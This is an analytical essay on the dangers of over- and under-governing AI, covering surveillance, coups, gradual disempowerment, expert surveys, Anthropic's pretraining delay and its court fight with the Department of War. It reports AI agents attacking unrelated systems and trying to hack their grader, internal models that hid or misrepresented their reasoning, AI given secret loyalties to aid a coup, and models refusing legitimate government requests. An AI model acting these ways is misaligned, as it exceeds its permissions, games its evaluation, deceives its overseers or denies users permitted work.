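A government that can watch for dangerous uses of AI may also be able to watch its critics. Evidence from China suggests how valuable that ability could be to a government. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared 9,267 episodes of unrest in China from 2014 to 2020 with nearly three million government contracts. They found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI in the three months after unrest in their area.

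Beraja and colleagues tested whether the purchases worked by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of the technology than elsewhere. This is a better test than comparing places with and without cameras, because officials cannot control the weather. However, officials do choose where to install the cameras, and places with many of them may have tightened control in other ways too. The study also found that companies with these contracts went on to develop more software, including products for private customers, so spending on repression helped to fund better AI.

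In the worst case, the repression would never end. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib (2005) that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes was that they did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China allowed fairly normal lives again after Mao. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a lasting regime would have to dominate a large part of the world, then eliminate foreign competition, resistance at home, and political and social change. No regime has come close to doing this. A world authority over AI might make the first step easier, and AI surveillance might help with the second.

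In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, Caplan warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the rationale for a world government, and that uniting the world might be more dangerous than the threats that prompted it (excerpted on Econlib, 2008). He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. Spread evenly, that is about half a percentage point per century.

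Caplan called his 5% figure a guess and said he had never lost a night's sleep over it. He also wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause, although the book had chapters on AI and engineered plagues. His view that world government is the greater danger depends on his belief that the other threats are less serious. Someone who accepted his 5% but gave AI a 10% chance of causing human extinction this century could reach the opposite conclusion.

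### States that break their own bans

A ban may stop everyone except the governments that enforce it. The Soviet Union was one of three official custodians of the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but it then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the government did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

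The treaty had no inspectors, so the case supports watching governments more closely as well as distrusting them. MIRI's draft includes inspections because the United States and China would not trust each other, but a purely national ban would have no foreign inspectors. If it exempted the army or the intelligence agencies, it would also remove the companies and independent researchers best able to work out what the exempt agencies were building.

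Governments may also handle a dangerous technology less carefully than firms do. In December 1949 the US government's plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine to test methods of detecting Soviet plants. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a privately owned power station, released about 15 curies of radioactive iodine. The public found out about the Hanford release in 1986.

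Hanford and Three Mile Island alone cannot show that governments are generally more careless, and Three Mile Island had a government regulator. Hanford had no outside body that could block its decisions. Until 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress then separated the two jobs because of the conflict of interest. A state-led AI project could recreate that conflict, since the government would be judging its own work, probably in secret. Having no rivals would help the project be careful only if its leaders were free to slow down, and they would not be if they thought another country was catching up.

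### Safety work in the wrong direction

Rules can make AI less safe even if nobody abuses them. In another of 1a3orn's stories, a safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities that the standard tests missed. But Congress wrote the rules before the invention that worries her, and the regulator will not approve the model until it gets better at recognising people with facial tattoos and piercings, so her manager tells her to work on nothing else.

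In a related story, a small group wants to run a harmless experiment on how AI models work internally. The regulator denies the group computing power but approves requests from defence contractors and big AI companies, which have long relationships with the government and whose requests fit its forms. The regulator's founders wanted to prevent extinction, but its staff follow procedures. 1a3orn cites a real parallel in US environmental law, which has exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects but not many similar renewable ones.

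1a3orn offers these fictional stories as patterns, not predictions. They assume that Alice would be free to investigate without the rules, but a company in a hurry might put her on product work if no law required safety staff. Misdirected rules do more damage where firms would have done better safety work voluntarily than where they would have done almost none.

### Development that moves elsewhere

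Strict rules in one country may push AI development to countries with weaker rules. 1a3orn imagines the United States shutting down its AI companies after a hit film frightens the public. Researchers leave for India and Australia, and China continues developing AI. Within four years, the world faces the same danger, but from more countries, some of them less concerned about safety.

Something similar happened with encryption. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption software, partly so its spies could keep reading foreign messages. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, and the government relaxed most of the restrictions the next year.

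AI development is harder to move than encryption was, because it depends on advanced chips that very few companies can make. That gives the United States and its allies some power over AI development abroad, although other countries can build their own factories, and better methods can reduce the number of chips a developer needs. A treaty would prevent relocation more reliably if every important country joined and complied, but it would need a stronger international authority, which worries Caplan.

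### AI-enabled coups

The Soviet and American programmes needed thousands of cooperative people, any of whom could have leaked or refused. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could let a few people, or even one, take over a country without much help. They focus on systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and describe three ways such systems could make a coup possible.

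One danger is that military robots could be made openly loyal to one leader. A president could insist that they put the president's orders first, and robots built to obey would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Competition with other countries could rush the armed forces into accepting such robots.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company could direct AI workers to train the next generation of models to serve him or her while appearing to obey the law. Those models would help build their successors and could pass the loyalty on. Eventually the armed forces might buy robots that passed every security test and then joined a coup.

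The other danger is that only a few officials or executives might have access to the best AI. They could use its advice and hacking ability to gain power gradually until nobody could stop them.

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), a post by the same three authors announcing their report, compares a coup with a takeover by AI itself. In both cases people build superhuman AI and the AI seizes power, but in a coup it does so for a small group. Making AI obedient would therefore help prevent a takeover by AI without preventing a coup, and could even make a coup easier.

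A single state-led project would by design have exclusive access to advanced AI, and its secrecy would make hidden loyalties harder to find. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* illustrates the danger with an invented story. Fearing China, the US government merges all American AI development under a secret council. The leading company, Apex, gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. Six years later, those advisers are quietly steering every major decision in favour of Apex and its partner. This is a form of regulatory capture in which the regulator relies on the company's AI for information, as well as on its experts.

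Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and a coup of this kind would require armed forces to hand over a lot of control without adequate checks. But a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power, so the machines might not have to replace a whole army.

Davidson and colleagues' argument counts against measures that put the best AI in fewer hands, including some meant to improve safety, but not against regulation in general. They want governments to oversee AI companies more closely, because an unsupervised company could also stage a coup. They also want several organisations to share access to the best systems, and governments to buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier.

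### A 23% chance of extreme power concentration

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The pseudonymous author published this forecast on November 26 in the newsletter of Forethought, the research group behind the coup report.

The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that both conditions would hold, and that such control was impossible otherwise, would put the overall chance at about 11.5%.

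More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader account for less of the risk, about 8 of the 23 percentage points, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

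All of this rests on the author's judgement. The model behind the forecast is simple, and its inputs are more detailed gut estimates, for which the author gives wide ranges. The model can make these estimates consistent with one another without making them accurate.

The 23% covers every route to extreme concentration, and an autocracy could overtake the democracies without anyone passing an AI law, so the figure doesn't estimate the harm that regulation would cause. Judging a law requires knowing how much it would raise or lower the 23%. For example, rules that slowed only the democracies would make the first route more likely, but letting courts and legislatures inspect a president's AI systems would make the second harder. A treaty that kept anyone from building superintelligence would prevent the first condition from being met, though a country that secretly broke the treaty might then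 have no competitors.

### Is regulation more dangerous than no regulation?

A dispute in April 2024 brought many of these arguments together. Tabarrok (2024) argued in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that people who worry about AI should not want governments to control it, because politicians have little reason to care about long-term global harm and good reason to develop AI for their own purposes, including weapons. He expected them to hold back useful applications while speeding up the most dangerous ones.

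Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, replied on the forum LessWrong that supporters of regulation already knew that governments often fail, but argued that "worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Another reader asked why anyone who distrusted politicians for their short terms would trust firms that care about the next quarter's profit.

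Tabarrok answered that firms plan further ahead than politicians. A retiring farmer will not ruin the soil in his last season, because that would lower the price of the farm. But this incentive prevents only harms that a buyer would pay to avoid. The price of a farm does not reflect the damage its pesticides do downstream, and the share price of an AI company does not reflect most of the harm the company could do to everyone else. Tabarrok accepted that firms' incentives are badly wrong in important ways, and said the question was whether governments could be relied on to improve them.

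Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, raised a different objection to Kokotajlo's argument. Ngo took the danger from AI seriously but thought that regulation strong enough to satisfy the most worried people had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe itself. It might lead to totalitarianism, or give control of AI to governments that are worse than companies at making it safe. He concluded that people who put the risk from AI at 10% might no longer be natural allies of those who put it above 80%.

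Suppose, for illustration, that strong regulation would halve the risk of an AI catastrophe but add an 8% risk of an equally bad catastrophe caused by government. For someone who puts the AI risk without regulation at 80%, regulation would lower the total risk to 48%. For someone who puts it at 10%, regulation would raise the total to 13%. These two people could agree on everything about governments and still disagree about the law, because regulation reduces the total risk only if the AI risk without it is above 16%.

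Ngo also quoted Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety theorist, who advised people who think humanity is almost certainly doomed to avoid drastic action. If they are right, they will probably lose anyway, and if they are wrong, they could wreck a world that would have been fine. This advice is good for someone who expects regulation to make little difference, but weaker for someone who expects it to prevent half of the danger. Kokotajlo compared the latter situation to operating on a patient who will probably die without surgery.

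Kokotajlo considered regulatory capture the most likely outcome of regulation and said this had made him question whether his work on the subject was helpful. He especially worried about a pause that would exempt the biggest companies. His minimum proposal was to make companies tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret AGI project. At the other extreme, he suggested confining AGI research to a single United Nations project, where many countries could watch the work and vote on each major training run. He also thought a simple pause would be harder to capture than complicated rules.

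The participants also disagreed about which choice would make totalitarianism more likely. One commenter feared that a selective pause would leave AGI to secretive central powers. Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarianism and who may have too, depending on the definition, thought AGI itself would increase the danger. He supported a pause partly to gain time to deal with that danger. Another commenter pointed out that leaving companies alone would not keep governments out of AI, because the companies already had their attention.

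The proposals ranged from a disclosure rule to a world monopoly, so "regulation" was too broad a word for the dispute. Disclosure exposes secret projects and gives a government little power. Ngo feared the proposals that would give a government a great deal of power, which are also the ones that might stop a determined developer.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should mostly avoid restricting who can have advanced AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI, like electricity or the internet, will change society a great deal, but over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They would rather make society resilient, meaning better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whatever caused it.

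Critics of restricting access to AI argue that as the cost of building a capable model falls, a government would need ever harsher enforcement to keep AI away from most people. They also argue that restrictions would leave the world dependent on a few models, so that one flaw could cause failures everywhere at once, and would give more power to the companies that owned those models. Restrictions could also, they say, deny defenders the good AI they need to find weaknesses before attackers do.

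Narayanan and Kapoor would put most protections close to where the harm would occur, rather than in the AI model. It is very hard to build a model that refuses to write fraudulent emails, because a fraudulent email can look exactly like a legitimate one. But email filters and web browsers can still block many attacks that use such emails. A laboratory that makes DNA to order can check what a customer is buying, whether or not the customer used AI to design it. Narayanan and Kapoor support some rules, such as whistleblower protection and requirements to report accidents. They prefer policies that would help even if their view of AI is wrong.

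This approach avoids most of the dangers of strong governance, but its success depends on the kind of attack. Windows on Theory expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, since cheap AI labour could fix bugs and install updates that hospitals and small businesses now neglect. The essay is less sure about biological weapons, because making and distributing a vaccine takes months, while a software fix can go out overnight. It therefore recommends having AI models refuse dangerous biological questions to give governments time to build better systems for detecting outbreaks and producing vaccines.

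Resilience is also little help against a disaster that leaves nobody able to recover, such as a superintelligence that people cannot shut down. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that scenario very speculative and expect people to keep control of AI systems through ordinary means, such as audits and limits on what a system can do. They also warn that concentrating AI in a few hands to prepare for it would make other dangers worse. Their case is strongest if AI's abilities spread slowly enough for society to adapt, and rapid progress since they wrote has made that less certain. Even if hospitals and schools adopted AI slowly, that would not protect anyone from a small group that adopted the best AI immediately.

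Resilience measures can also be coercive. Windows on Theory lists stay-at-home orders as a possible defence against an engineered pandemic, and governments would issue them under the same kinds of emergency powers that many governments abused during Covid-19.

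## What dangers come from governing AI too little?

Weak governance of AI still leaves someone in charge of it. Where no law covers a decision, it is left to a company, a military commander, or an official relying on a law written for something else.

Companies decide which requests their models refuse and who may use the most capable ones. The Pentagon set the main US policy on autonomous weapons in an internal directive in 2012 and rewrote it in 2023 without needing a vote in Congress. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for theft after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shoplifter. No federal law governed how police could use such a match. Detroit accepted limits on the practice when it settled his lawsuit in 2024.

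AI can also extend an existing power by reducing the work needed to use it. An official who takes a minute to read a message would need more than eight years of full-time work to read a million. That workload used to protect most people's messages, whatever the law allowed, and AI removes that protection.

### Competition between developers

A company that slows down to make its AI safer bears the whole cost of the delay, but most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a six-month delay would cost a company $10 billion and reduce the expected damage from accidents by $50 billion, including $1 billion that the company would have borne. The delay would leave the world at least $40 billion better off and the company $9 billion worse off. Much of the $10 billion would be business lost to rivals, so a delay would cost each company less if all of them had to delay.

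In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one.

Competition can also reward caution. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But this works only for practices that recruits or customers can see and care about, and Amodei is not a neutral source. He also accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is real, and he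 wants legislation.

A national law might just move the problem from companies to countries. US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to a passage from Amodei's essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). That limits how long the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead, but leaves room for shorter delays.

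Existing law can make it harder for AI companies to show restraint. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei noted that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law, for example, generally bars rivals from agreeing to limit output, so a government might have to act before companies could slow down together.

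### Power inside companies

Outsiders can test a product, but they have few ways to check what a company does with a model it never sells. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that their staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Keeping them internal would deny access to criminals, but also to the customers and academics who might find the models' flaws. The companies could still use the models to speed up their own research or plan their lobbying.

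Companies might also gain influence over the governments that are supposed to regulate them. CFR, a US foreign policy think tank, surveyed 350 experts on the future of AI and found that regulatory capture was among their top concerns. The heads of several AI companies joined world leaders at the G7 summit in June 2026 to discuss how to govern AI. Their presence shows how much access they have, though it does not prove capture, since governments need their technical knowledge.

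People who prefer restraint can answer that companies have no army or police and depend on others for chips and electricity. A government can also see a company becoming too powerful and stop it, as Forethought's forecast assumed. New rules might make the problem worse by driving out smaller rivals.

This is a good argument against licensing, but it assumes that governments can see what companies are doing. If the best models stay inside the companies, a government may need at least a disclosure rule to find out about them. Governments may also have less time to react. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. If developers now make a year's worth of progress in three months, a three-month lead represents as much progress as a one-year lead used to.

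Solving this problem also conflicts with solving the previous one. Less competition would make it easier for companies to slow down, but it would leave fewer rivals to keep the leader in check.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose control of their future without any company or government seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. Employers need workers, shops need customers with wages, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. According to the paper, this need gives people an influence that is less visible than deliberate actions such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, but matters more. If AI replaces people in these roles, that influence disappears. Deliberate influence weakens too, because a strike achieves little if nobody needs the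 strikers.

In the United States, pay for labour accounts for about 60% of GDP and consumer spending for about 70%, so companies sell mostly to people who earn wages. If wages shrank, more production would go to AI companies and their machines. People might still live comfortably on dividends or government payments but lose their say over where the economy was heading. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities.

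AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens. Governments funded by oil revenue already are, and they tend to be less responsive to the public. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would be in much the same position. It could also use AI to detect and suppress unrest, so it would have less to fear from a revolt.

All of this could happen without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision could lose business to one that doesn't. Employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but have few such obligations for AI, so the law already favours replacing people. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of their profits opposing laws that would slow it. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

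Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their account leaves out how people would respond. It includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back. People who saw their jobs and influence disappearing would probably organise, and the resulting conflict could slow, redirect or reverse the spread of AI. People who expect AI to replace them could change its course even before the losses came, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money.

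If Jedlička is right, people are less likely to lose power smoothly, but the alternative he describes includes major social conflict. His objection is also a weak argument for leaving AI ungoverned, because laws are one of the main ways people resist losing power. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the objection, arguing that AI could make it harder for people to organise by helping states shape opinion and predict protests.

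Sceptics have a better argument from history, because labour's share of US GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, despite electrification and computers. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, whereas AI could eventually do nearly all cognitive work. If they are right, the past stability of labour's share is weak evidence about its future.

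Stronger governance would not automatically help, because governments have their own reasons to replace people with AI. Unlike human officials, AI systems under a government's control would not take bribes or refuse orders on principle. Having strong democratic institutions before AI replaces people may matter more than the amount of government. Norway remained a democracy after it struck oil in 1969, probably in part because its democratic institutions were already strong.

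### Laws written after a disaster

Waiting to regulate AI can also lead to more government power than acting early would. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow, but legislatures can move very fast after a disaster.

President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and only one senator voted against it. Several of its surveillance provisions resembled proposals that Congress had earlier declined to pass. From 2006 the surveillance court interpreted the act's section on business records as allowing the National Security Agency to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The collection lasted until 2015, although a government oversight board reported in 2014 that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation.

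A serious AI disaster could lead to a similar law, made up of whatever proposals were available. One warning came in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that evaluated their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

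The case for waiting to regulate AI is that regulators will know more later. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. A detailed law passed that year might have regulated the wrong things.

An early law does not prevent a later crackdown either. Congress tightened US drug law after thalidomide even though the existing law had worked. Some disasters lead to hardly any law, as happened after the early deaths from leaded petrol. The danger of hurried legislation is therefore a better reason to build expertise and draft moderate rules in advance than to pass strict ones immediately.

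### A survey of 272 experts

Nobody can calculate how likely these dangers are, but for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries for their estimates. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three rounds.

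The list contained 24 risks, and experts rated only those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. Experts answered once assuming that governments and organisations would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

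| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Governance failure, meaning rules and oversight that do not keep pace with AI, was one of 24 risks that experts assessed. Saeri and colleagues give a single range, 14–17%, for the chance that governance failure and competitive dynamics would each cause a catastrophe without new safeguards, which suggests about 14% for governance failure. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. They expected safeguards to help more with racing between developers than with concentration of power. One explained that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

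These figures are probably too high. Only 20% of the 826 experts invited directly or through colleagues took part, and others volunteered, so the panel may have been unusually worried. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

The figures also cover events much milder than the end of civilisation. A single $100 billion loss would count as a catastrophe, so these percentages are not directly comparable to the chance of a permanent tyranny. It would also be a mistake to combine them as if the risks were independent. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85%, but here one event could fall under several categories.

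Comparing the two columns does not show what a law would achieve either. "Pragmatic" efforts could include voluntary measures by companies, and different experts may have imagined very different policies. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask about the costs or side effects of safeguards. The survey is good evidence that specialists worry about weak governance, but not that they would prefer any particular alternative.

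### Can companies restrain themselves?

Governments would have less reason to act if companies slowed down voluntarily. Anthropic offered an example in November 2026, when it delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that no security incident prompted it. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it acts as intended.

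*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects the training delay to have much less effect. He works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

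The 14-day wait could matter more. Lifland estimates that if it applied to every new model while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

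*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even during a 60-day wait, researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which would be only slightly worse. The paper also used the AI Futures Project's model, so its results are not independent confirmation. The 126-day delay from a 60-day wait is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

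Days of delay are an incomplete measure of success. Stopping a spy from stealing the model would make the extra six weeks worthwhile, even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date. Supporters of voluntary restraint can also point out that Anthropic acted without waiting for Congress and announced the delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut.

Anthropic's decision does not bind its rivals, and Anthropic can reverse it. Amodei proposes that governments should be able to stop companies from releasing dangerous models, and from training them or using them internally. Lifland sees "many huge problems" with that power but prefers it to trusting companies to judge their own activities.

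The Axios report from the same month raises doubts about whether companies will hold back when it matters most. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety.

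OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The sources were unnamed, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article doesn't establish how common these fears are. Still, the sources have inside knowledge, and they doubt the judgement of the executives on whom voluntary restraint depends.

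### Rules that limit the state

Some governance could also make tyranny less likely, because a law can restrict how officials use AI as well as how companies use it. If AI replaced the soldiers and officials who can refuse an order, a state would gain power over its citizens even if the legislature passed no AI law, and coups might become easier too. Legal limits would then have to provide some of the protection that the need for human cooperation provides now. For example, a law could ban automated searches of political messages or require military AI to refuse illegal orders.

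In the earlier worked example, governance could only add to the risk of tyranny, by 3% × *g*², where *g* is its strength from 0 to 1. Suppose instead that a state with no rules on its own use of AI also poses a 2% risk of tyranny, and that governance reduces this part to 2% × (1 − *g*)². The total risk of tyranny would then be 2% with no governance, 1.2% at a *g* of 0.4, and 3% at full strength. Someone who cared only about avoiding tyranny would choose 0.4 rather than zero. If the risk of an AI catastrophe were also counted, the best *g* would be about 0.8, slightly higher than the earlier example's 0.75 or so.

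Some evidence suggests that legal limits can work. The FBI ran far fewer Section 702 searches for information about Americans as the rules tightened, but the United States had auditors and a court to enforce those rules. Limits will probably work worst under a ruler who controls the courts and can ignore them, which is where people need them most. Legislators also tend to exempt the most dangerous users. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes.

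The benefit also depends on what a law contains. A law that licensed AI companies but did not cover intelligence agencies would give the state more power without restricting its own use of AI.

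## How have governments used their powers over AI so far?

Where the law does not limit how a state uses AI, a company can try to set limits by contract. Anthropic tried this with the US military, and in early 2026 the government responded by using powers Congress had created to stop sabotage.

### From a contract dispute to a security threat

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed the department some uses that it denied ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. But its terms always banned lethal autonomous warfare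 and mass surveillance of Americans.

In autumn 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

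The department held that the military, acting within the law, should decide how to fight and that no company should have a veto. It also had practical worries. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department the company had no objection to that use.

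On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under both Section 3252, which covers the military's most sensitive computer systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under the 2018 act go straight to a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic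 had to sue in two places.

### The August ruling

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its main claims. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Lin took this to mean covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

She also found the evidence thin. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo that Michael wrote on March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, change or shut down a model running on the department's systems. The department then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version instead, although the department tests each version and decides when to install it.

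Hegseth had skipped safeguards that Congress wrote into the law. It required him to consider less intrusive measures and explain to congressional committees why those measures would not work, but his letters contained no such explanation. The department's regulations called for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead while he was negotiating the contract. On March 4, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about a new draft: "I think we are very close here."

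Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael had complained in a memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the government punished the company a day after Amodei publicly refused its terms. The government therefore had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. It failed, partly because its lawyers said Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever contract it signed, which implied that accepting the terms would not have removed the risk. Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before punishing it.

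Lin's ruling left the department free to stop buying Claude, but it struck down the Section 3252 designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised that order. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his powers.

### The September ruling

On September 25 the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), by Judge Gregory Katsas, relies on the broader wording of the 2018 act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product and does not mention an adversary. Anthropic's motives do not matter under the majority's reading of "manipulate". *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a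 trade group that backed Anthropic in court, explains that the majority gave the word a neutral dictionary meaning, roughly to control skilfully.

The majority then pointed out that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that such restrictions had more than once stopped government users from getting what they asked for. The dispute over the military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

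Any army could legitimately worry about that prospect, but the evidence that Claude posed such a risk is weaker. In one known case, Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every advanced AI model is a black box in this sense, and the government had conceded in San Francisco that Anthropic's was no riskier in this respect than others.

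On free speech, the majority drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints its reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department gave it a contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons. The department acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. The majority also held that the department had given Anthropic prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion. On the policy itself, Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

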